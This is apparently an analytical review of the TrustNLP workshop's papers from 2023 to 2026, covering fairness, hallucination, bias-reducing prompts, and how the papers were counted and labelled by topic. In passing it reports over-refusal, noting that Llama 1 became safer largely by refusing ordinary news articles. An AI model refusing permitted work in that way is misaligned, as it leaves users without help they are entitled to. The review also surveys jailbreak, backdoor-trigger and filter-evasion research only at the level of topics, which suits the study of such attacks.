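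The results on the other two datasets make it doubtful that splitting up questions caused HGOT's advantage on FEVER. HotPotQA's questions require combining several facts, so splitting should help most there. But HGOT got 47.4% exactly right and its closest rival 47.2%, and the rival did better on a measure that gives credit for partly correct answers. The advantage on FEVER may come mostly from collecting and ranking more passages, which also takes more searches and more calls to the model than looking the question up once.

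Three other papers in Ovalle and colleagues' volume are about fact-checking or evaluating models. Zarharan and colleagues found that GPT-4 was best at checking public health claims when models were given no examples, but that open models matched and sometimes passed it when given examples or fine-tuned. GenCeption, by Lele Cao and colleagues, needs no human labels to test models that handle images. It repeatedly describes a picture and generates a new one from the description, then measures how far the result drifts. Patel and colleagues deliberately damaged summaries of call-centre conversations and found that existing metrics for summary quality had clear limitations.

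### Confidence and hallucination in late 2026

Overconfidence persisted beyond the models of 2023, and *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (August 2026) treats it as an established finding about language models. The study compares three ways of expressing doubt: hedging words such as "might", declining to answer, and giving a numerical score. Some of the test stories contain enough evidence to settle a yes-or-no question, and others do not. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro had measured only the numerical scores, but a model that states poor percentages might still decline to answer when it should.

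The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model guesses instead of declining to answer. The rate counts only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. If a model failed on 20 of 100 questions, a rate of 60% would mean that it gave 12 wrong answers and admitted ignorance 8 times. The rates that the company published in autumn 2026 varied widely between leading models.

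Such a wide spread among leading models suggests that frequent guessing is avoidable and depends a good deal on how developers train their models. It also means that a model's general ability is a poor guide to whether it will answer "I don't know" instead of guessing.

### Fairness and explanations

Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023) asked whether making a classifier fairer also improves its explanations, and whether improving its explanations makes it fairer. Their paper, *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, is cited here as a preprint and also appears in the 2024 volume. An explanation here is the set of words or paragraphs that the classifier relied on, and it is plausible if people pick out the same ones.

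The two datasets, BIOS and ECtHR, are in English. BIOS contains short biographies, and the classifier predicts which of five medical occupations each person has. The groups are men and women; 91% of the nurses are women and 85% of the surgeons are men. ECtHR contains cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and the classifier predicts which article of the convention a state violated. The groups are Eastern European states and all other states.

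Brandl and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, with five methods meant to improve fairness. Three deal with unequal representation, for example by repeating biographies of male nurses or replacing "he" and "she" with "they". The other two penalise overconfident predictions, on the theory that a highly confident model has probably found a shortcut. Three further methods aim to improve explanations by having one network select the most important parts of the text and a second classify the text from those parts alone.

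In the table, "worst group" is the F1 score, averaged over classes, for the group on which the classifier performs worse. "Agreement" is the share of the passages marked in the reference explanations that the model also ranked highest. People marked the words for BIOS, while the ECtHR markings were extracted automatically from the cases.

| Training | BIOS worst group | BIOS agreement | ECtHR worst group | ECtHR agreement |
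|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.5 | 52.0 | 83.1 | 48.8 |
| Fairness methods | 82.5–85.6 | 45.5–49.4 | 80.6–84.2 | 49.2–50.5 |
| Explanation methods | 81.8–82.4 | 44.3–50.7 | 80.8–82.6 | 50.9–57.1 |

The fairness methods made explanations less plausible on BIOS and slightly more plausible on ECtHR. They also often failed to make the models fairer. Only one of the five improved performance for the worst-performing group on BIOS, by 0.1 points. Brandl and colleagues conclude that fairness and explainability are "orthogonal", meaning that improving one does not improve the other.

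Brandl and colleagues' results depended heavily on which version of BIOS they used. For an artificial version, they removed every male nurse and psychologist and every female surgeon, dentist and physician from the training data. The ordinary classifier then scored zero on male nurses, as did most of the fairness methods, but the method that neutralises gendered words scored 61.5. On the real data, where the bias is milder, the same method left the widest gap between men and women of all the methods.

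### When cheaper training makes bias worse

Retraining all of a model's weights for each new task takes a lot of computation. Developers can instead add adapter modules, which are small trainable parts, and leave the original weights frozen. In LoRA, a popular type of adapter, a layer's output for input x changes from Wx to Wx + BAx, where W is the frozen weight matrix and B and A are thin matrices that training adjusts. If W is 768 by 768, it has about 590,000 entries, while B and A with an inner dimension of 16 have about 25,000 together.

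Bui and von der Wense (2024), in *The Trade-off between Performance, Efficiency, and Fairness in Adapter Modules*, compared LoRA and another adapter with full retraining. They used four older language models, two datasets of toxic comments and the full BIOS dataset, which covers 28 professions. With the adapters, accuracy mostly fell by less than one point, and each pass through the training data was about 30% faster.

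For toxic comments, they measured fairness by equalised odds, which requires a classifier to catch toxic comments at the same rate, and wrongly flag harmless ones at the same rate, whether or not a comment mentions a given group. The results were mixed. On one dataset, LoRA made the largest model 4.9 points less fair on religion and a smaller one 4.7 points fairer on race.

Bui and von der Wense found a clearer pattern when they sorted the results by how biased the fully retrained model was. Adapters added little bias where that model had little, but where it was already biased, they sometimes greatly increased the bias and sometimes greatly reduced it. Some of this spread may be noise, because error rates for rarely mentioned groups are hard to estimate, and a noisy estimate is more likely to look like a large bias. Their advice to check each case is still sound, because a developer who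 switches to adapters to save money can't assume that an earlier fairness audit still holds.

### Reducing bias with instructions

Many companies use models whose weights they cannot change. In *BELIEVE*, Bauer, Mehrabi and colleagues (2024) propose that these companies add a model-written instruction to the prompt. Four of the paper's six authors also organised the workshop.

The system gives a small model five example instructions, such as one asking for equal treatment, and the model writes a new one. The system adds the new instruction to a set of test prompts, collects the target model's replies and scores the instruction by the share of replies with neutral sentiment. If the new instruction scores higher than the worst example, it replaces that example. After 100 rounds, people choose among the best candidates. Bauer and colleagues tested the chosen instructions on BOLD, a collection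 of sentence openings about people of different genders, races and political views.

The table shows the percentage of negative replies before and after adding the generated instruction. Regard measures attitude towards the group, while sentiment measures the tone of the whole text.

| Model and topic | Sentiment | Regard |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-IML, gender | 11.7 → 9.2 | 11.7 → 6.5 |
| OPT-IML, race | 13.8 → 24.0 | 13.7 → 36.9 |
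| AlexaTM, gender | 12.4 → 10.2 | 4.0 → 5.5 |
| AlexaTM, race | 13.3 → 7.2 | 5.7 → 4.0 |

On race, the instruction made OPT-IML's replies far more negative. Neutral replies also rose, from 28.2% to 35.0%, so the instruction met the standard used to select it. Positive replies fell by more than neutral replies rose, and negative replies accounted for the difference.

A more serious problem is that Bauer and colleagues call a model biased if it is disproportionately negative about protected groups, but their scores pool all the groups under a topic. A model could become more positive about every group without reducing the difference between them. One instruction generated for race was only to provide additional information that would be helpful to users, and did not mention race or fairness. If it lowered the negative scores, it probably did so by changing the general tone.

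One fixed instruction also can't suit every question. If a story mentions a nurse and a surgeon without giving their sex, the right answer to "Which one is the woman?" is that nobody can tell. If the story does give their sex, a model told always to stay neutral may refuse to say. *DeCAP* (2025) describes a method that checks whether a question is ambiguous, chooses an instruction to fit, and then adds neutral guidance drawn from outside knowledge. It clearly outperformed earlier methods of this kind on two question-answering benchmarks, so better prompts could still reduce models' bias in 2025.

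Ovalle and colleagues' volume includes two more papers on bias. Setzu and colleagues developed FairBelief, a prompting method that reveals models' assumptions, and found hurtful assumptions about specific genders in English models that otherwise performed well. Fan Yang and colleagues added a removable filter to an image-captioning model. The filter replaced more than 99% of gendered words with neutral ones but slightly reduced caption quality.

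### Whether the goals conflict

In their review of the workshop's first six years, Gupta and colleagues call the recognition that "trust dimensions conflict" the defining contribution of 2024. They rely mainly on papers by Brandl and colleagues and by Bui and von der Wense, which do not quite support that claim. Two goals conflict if progress on one tends to set back the other. Brandl and colleagues found only that the two goals they studied did not move together, which is a weaker claim. In Bui and von der Wense's experiments, more efficient training made models less fair in some cases and fairer in others.

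A developer can hope to have both fairness and explainability if the two are independent, though each has to be worked on separately. If they conflict, the developer has to decide how much of one to give up.

All three explanation methods lowered the worst group's score on both datasets, which is the best evidence of conflict in these two papers. On ECtHR they also made explanations more plausible, so there was a real trade-off. But these methods hide most of the text from the classifier, and overall accuracy fell too, so the worst group's lower score may only reflect a general loss. Fu and colleagues' Llama 1 is a clearer case of two goals in conflict, because it became safer largely by refusing ordinary news articles.

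Researchers still disagree about how explainability relates to fairness. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, a 2026 study of hate speech detection, notes that some earlier work found explanations useful for detecting and reducing bias, while other work doubted their reliability. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that fairness, accuracy and explainability are in a structural tension that better engineering cannot remove.

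One of Brandl and colleagues' results is some evidence against that view. On the court cases, a method that penalises overconfident predictions raised overall accuracy, the worst group's score and the plausibility of explanations, each by about a point. But the gap between the groups widened from 0.2 to 2.9 points because the better-served group gained more. Whether that counts as a conflict depends on whether fairness means improving results for the worst-off group or treating the groups alike. A structural limit could also still exist, since an ordinary classifier may have room to improve on every measure before reaching it.

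## How large the safety share was, and how the workshop compared with other venues

Safety papers made up a slightly larger share of the TrustNLP proceedings in 2024 than in 2023, but only because the 2024 proceedings contained fewer papers. In their review, Gupta and colleagues labelled all 144 archival papers from the workshop's six editions by topic and counted three safety papers in each of those two years. Seven of the review's thirteen authors had organised the 2024 workshop, but the review lists the label for each paper, so anyone can check the labelling.

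### The six labels

Gupta and colleagues call their labels trust dimensions. They took most of them from two benchmarks for language models, DecodingTrust and TrustLLM, and added explainability because it dominated the workshop's first two volumes. A paper gets a label only if the topic is one of its main focuses, so it can have several labels or none.

- Fairness and bias covers social bias in models, and also toxicity.
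- Robustness covers attacks and defences, including jailbreaks and red teaming.
- Privacy covers anonymising text, extracting training data from a model and making a model forget what it learned.
- Machine ethics and safety covers alignment with human values, guardrails, harmful content and moral reasoning.
- Truthfulness covers hallucination, factual accuracy and calibration.
- Explainability covers methods for interpreting a model's decisions or its internal workings.

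One author labelled every paper from its title and abstract. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Amazon's Nova Lite 2.0, did the same from the same instructions. All three gave identical labels to 87 papers. For the other 57, the same author reviewed the models' labels and made the final decision, so the published counts are largely one person's judgement.

| Dimension | 2023 (28 papers) | 2024 (21) | 2025 (38) | 2026 (41) |
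|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and bias | 6 (21%) | 6 (29%) | 7 (18%) | 6 (15%) |
| Robustness | 6 (21%) | 5 (24%) | 8 (21%) | 8 (20%) |
| Privacy | 6 (21%) | 0 (0%) | 1 (3%) | 1 (2%) |
| Machine ethics and safety | 3 (11%) | 3 (14%) | 3 (8%) | 9 (22%) |
| Truthfulness | 6 (21%) | 5 (24%) | 14 (37%) | 13 (32%) |
| Explainability | 2 (7%) | 3 (14%) | 2 (5%) | 13 (32%) |

Between 2023 and 2024, the number of papers fell by one each for robustness and truthfulness and did not change for fairness and safety. The shares of all four topics still rose, because the 2024 volume had seven fewer papers overall and none on privacy. In a volume of 21 papers, one paper accounts for nearly five percentage points, so a rise from 11% to 14% is too small to be meaningful.

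The larger changes came later, when truthfulness went from 5 papers to 14 in 2025 and safety from 3 to 9 in 2026. Gupta and colleagues describe "steady growth" in safety, but the six yearly counts are 0, 2, 3, 3, 3 and 9, so the number was nearly flat from 2022 to 2025 and then tripled. Safety's share of the volume peaked in 2022, at two papers out of eight. One examined Delphi, a model the Allen Institute for AI built to make moral judgements, and the other was about trust and responsibility in outsourced AI.

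The review's figures contain small inconsistencies that don't change the overall picture. For 2026, the text gives 8 safety papers and 11 on explainability, while the table gives 9 and 13. The abstract says 37% of papers in 2025 and 2026 were on truthfulness, but that is the figure for 2025 alone; the share for the two years together was 34%.

### Whether a jailbreak paper counts as safety

The instructions class jailbreaks and red teaming as robustness, which affects the count more than anything else. In 2024 the human labeller counted three papers as safety: Fu and colleagues' on refusing harmful documents, Khalatbari and colleagues' on flat minima, and one about a chatbot with a therapist. Sonnet 5 counted four, adding Upadhayay and Behzadan's jailbreak paper. Nova Lite 2.0 counted those four plus Lal and colleagues' search for new attacks on safety classifiers.

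The choice of labeller even decides whether safety grew:

| Labeller | Safety papers in 2023 | Safety papers in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3 of 28 (11%) | 3 of 21 (14%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 28 (0%) | 4 of 21 (19%) |
| Nova Lite 2.0 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 21 (24%) |

Sonnet's count of zero for 2023 is defensible. The three papers the human counted cover social media users' opinions of machine translation, classifiers that follow explicitly stated human values, and GPT-3's responses to sensitive topics. Only the last comes close to what people now mean by LLM safety. That year's robustness papers dealt with altered words, hidden triggers and the extraction of training data. No title in TrustNLP's *The Third Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing* (2023) mentions jailbreaks or red teaming.

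If safety means keeping a language model from producing harmful text, or keeping harmful text from getting past a filter, the number of safety papers rose from at most one in the 2023 volume to five in 2024. Under a broader definition that counts every paper labelled robustness or safety once, the share changed little between those years, from 32% to 33%, and was 29% in 2025 and 37% in 2026. Papers on attack and defence made up about a third of the workshop throughout, but around 2024 the target changed from older classifiers to chat models and their filters.

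The 2025 figure is low mostly because of how the papers were labelled. The human labeller classed all six of that volume's papers on jailbreaks or red teaming as robustness only. One of the three papers labelled as safety is about querying data from internet-connected devices. The 2026 labels have the same problem. In their text, Gupta and colleagues use Bakman and colleagues' proof about black-box testing and Xue and colleagues' work on over-refusal as examples of safety research, but their labels class both papers as robustness only.

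Gupta and colleagues measured how well the labellers agreed with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of papers on which two labellers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses the label. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

For example, suppose two readers each mark 20 of the 144 papers as safety, and 12 of those papers are the same. They agree on 128 papers, the 12 that both marked and the 116 that neither did, so pₒ is 0.89. But pₑ is 0.76 because both readers leave most papers unmarked, so kappa is only 0.54.

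The human's first labels agreed least with the models' labels on safety, out of the six dimensions, with a kappa of 0.53 for Sonnet 5 and 0.51 for Nova Lite 2.0. On privacy, where the boundaries are clearer, kappa was 0.88 for both. The review also reports that each model matched the human on more than 90% of individual decisions. This is less impressive than it sounds, because each paper involves six yes-or-no decisions and most of the answers are no. A labeller who always said no would match the final labels about 82% of the time.

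### Papers the count leaves out

The review covers only archival papers, which excludes 19 of the 40 accepted in 2024. The organisers had accepted 41 papers in 2023, nearly the same number, but only 13 of those were missing from the proceedings. In 2025 the number missing fell to 7 or 8. Of the 45 papers accepted that year, 37 were printed according to the preface to TrustNLP's *The 5th Workshop on Trustworthy NLP* (2025), while Gupta and colleagues count 38.

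The 2024 volume is therefore the least complete of the three. The true share was 8% (3 of 40) if none of the 19 missing papers was about safety, and 55% if all of them were. Both extremes are unlikely, but even four or five safety papers among the 19 would matter far more than the change from 11% to 14%. There might well have been that many, since jailbreaks were a popular topic at the time and researchers studying them may have been aiming for larger conferences.

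The organisers' preface to TrustNLP 2024 doesn't help in measuring the safety share, because the sentence listing the papers' topics is identical to the one in the 2023 preface. The list includes privacy, although none of the 21 printed papers got that label. The repetition probably also explains why safety is missing. The 2025 preface has a new list, which includes jailbreaking.

Three of the 21 printed papers got no label. The first is GenCeption, a method for testing image models without human annotations. In the second, Adilazuarda compared ways of detecting machine-written text, from simple classifiers to fine-tuned language models. The third is a case study by Bohacek and Bravansky in which XGBoost, an older method that combines many decision trees, beat GPT-4 at classifying news. Yoo and colleagues also studied the detection of machine-written text. They found that a detector's score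 depends partly on the prompt used to produce the text, so a detector given only the text can be wrong. Cecchini and colleagues built a leaderboard that compares language models on robustness, accuracy and toxicity.

### From explanations to chat models and back

The TrustNLP series began online on 10 June 2021. The preface to the *First Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives virtual assistants, recommendation systems and personal healthcare management as typical uses of AI. Five of the eight papers that year were about explainability, as were four of the eight in 2022. Researchers mostly wanted to know why a classifier had made a particular decision.

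The 2023 volume, the first after the release of ChatGPT, had 28 papers. Gupta and colleagues argue from this and later changes that the workshop's topics follow new AI capabilities with a delay of some months. This is plausible for truthfulness, which had no papers in the first two years and six in 2023, since invented facts became a much bigger problem once millions of people were using chatbots. It is less convincing for robustness. The 2023 papers include a defence of the 2018 model BERT against hidden triggers, an attack on models for Tibetan script, and an adaptation of English attacks to Chinese, all of which researchers could have written without ChatGPT. Gupta and colleagues also found the pattern in a review of only six past editions, and they say it may not hold in future.

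Explainability returned in 2026 in a different form. Most of the new papers examine a model's internal activity directly, or change it and observe the effect. Sahoo and colleagues studied linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on that activity, and found that probes that seemed to detect the kind of reasoning a model was doing were instead detecting the format of the task. Bugaud found that editing a single layer of a model easily damages its recall of facts but rarely repairs it. Several of these papers could also count as safety research, since developers hope to use such methods to control what models do.

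### Other workshops

Researchers with a paper on LLM safety had several places to send it in 2024. The Responsible Language Models workshop, at the AAAI conference in Vancouver in February, was the closest to TrustNLP in scope. Its call for papers (ReLM, 2023) covers explainability, privacy, bias, robustness and uncertainty, and adds the governance of language models. It does not mention jailbreaks or red teaming.

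NAACL's schedule lists the Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms (WOAH) at the same conference as TrustNLP, one day earlier. WOAH had a narrower subject, but its *Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms 2024* (2024) invited papers from a wider range of disciplines, including law, politics, psychology and sociology as well as computer science. Lal and colleagues' paper on toxic comments would have fitted there too, so TrustNLP's count probably misses some of the safety work presented in Mexico City that week.

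The workshops at machine-learning conferences leaned more towards security. Jieyu Zhao, who helped organise TrustNLP, also helped organise ICLR's *Secure and Trustworthy Large Language Models* workshop on 11 May 2024. Its call for submissions covers hidden triggers, adversarial attacks, privacy leaks, copyright and plagiarism, toxic speech and hallucination (SeT LLM, 2024). It does not list fairness, which was TrustNLP's most common topic that year. A NeurIPS 2024 workshop was entirely about red teaming and measuring the limits of generative models, and included time for the results of a competition (Red Teaming GenAI, 2024).

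TrustNLP publishes papers in its proceedings unless their authors opt out, whereas the ICLR workshop had no proceedings and only posted accepted papers online. The ICLR workshop limited the main text to four pages and allowed papers that were under review elsewhere. As with TrustNLP's non-archival option, an author could show early results there and still submit the full paper to a major conference. The NeurIPS workshop took papers of four to nine pages, closer to TrustNLP's eight. The four-page limit seems to have suited people, because SeT-LLM (2026) kept it for an August 2026 edition that also covered guardrails for AI agents.

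ACL members proposed a special interest group on security in July 2023, and the group held its first workshop, LLMSEC, at the 2025 ACL conference. The volume, *The First Workshop on LLM Security*, is mostly about attacks and safeguards, including ways to get past filters meant to catch jailbreaks. Some of its authors had published at TrustNLP. Upadhayay and Behzadan contributed a multilingual content filter a year after their mixed-language jailbreak. Fraser, who had worked on the 2022 paper on Delphi, co-wrote one showing that fine-tuning makes models less safe.

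LLMSEC was also more selective, accepting 16 of 34 submissions (47%), which its organisers say they chose on quality alone. TrustNLP accepted 91% in 2024, compared with 72% in 2023 and 68% in 2025, so it was unusually lenient that year. Its reviewers rejected almost a third of the papers in 2025, so they must have considered quality as well as relevance.

### The wider field

Research on attacking language models was growing much faster than TrustNLP's safety count. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu et al., 2024) surveys work on red teaming, and its appendix lists two attack papers dated 2022, more than 80 from 2023 and about 50 from 2024, the year the survey first appeared. The survey concentrates on recent work, which exaggerates the rise, but the rise was clearly steep. Only one of the 21 papers in TrustNLP's 2024 volume presented a new jailbreak for chat models, so most such attacks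 were evidently published elsewhere.

Gupta and colleagues reach the more flattering conclusion that TrustNLP's mix of topics closely follows the field's. They searched the main programmes of four conferences (ACL, NAACL, EACL and EMNLP) from 2021 to 2026 for titles containing any of 30 words such as "bias", "jailbreak" or "hallucination", and found 2,169 papers. They had Sonnet 5 label these papers and compared the results with its labels for TrustNLP. Using one labeller for both sets was sensible, because any tendency to under-count safety would affect both.

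The published figure pools all six years, so TrustNLP could match the average overall while being well ahead or behind in any one year. The title search also affects the result, since it can miss a calibration paper with a title like "Overconfidence is Key". The comparison covers only papers about trust, so it can't show whether safety was taking up more of the conferences' programmes as a whole.

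The four conferences also belong to the same association as TrustNLP and share many of its authors and reviewers, so one would expect similar topics. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not extend to ICLR and NeurIPS, which hosted two of the more security-focused workshops of 2024.
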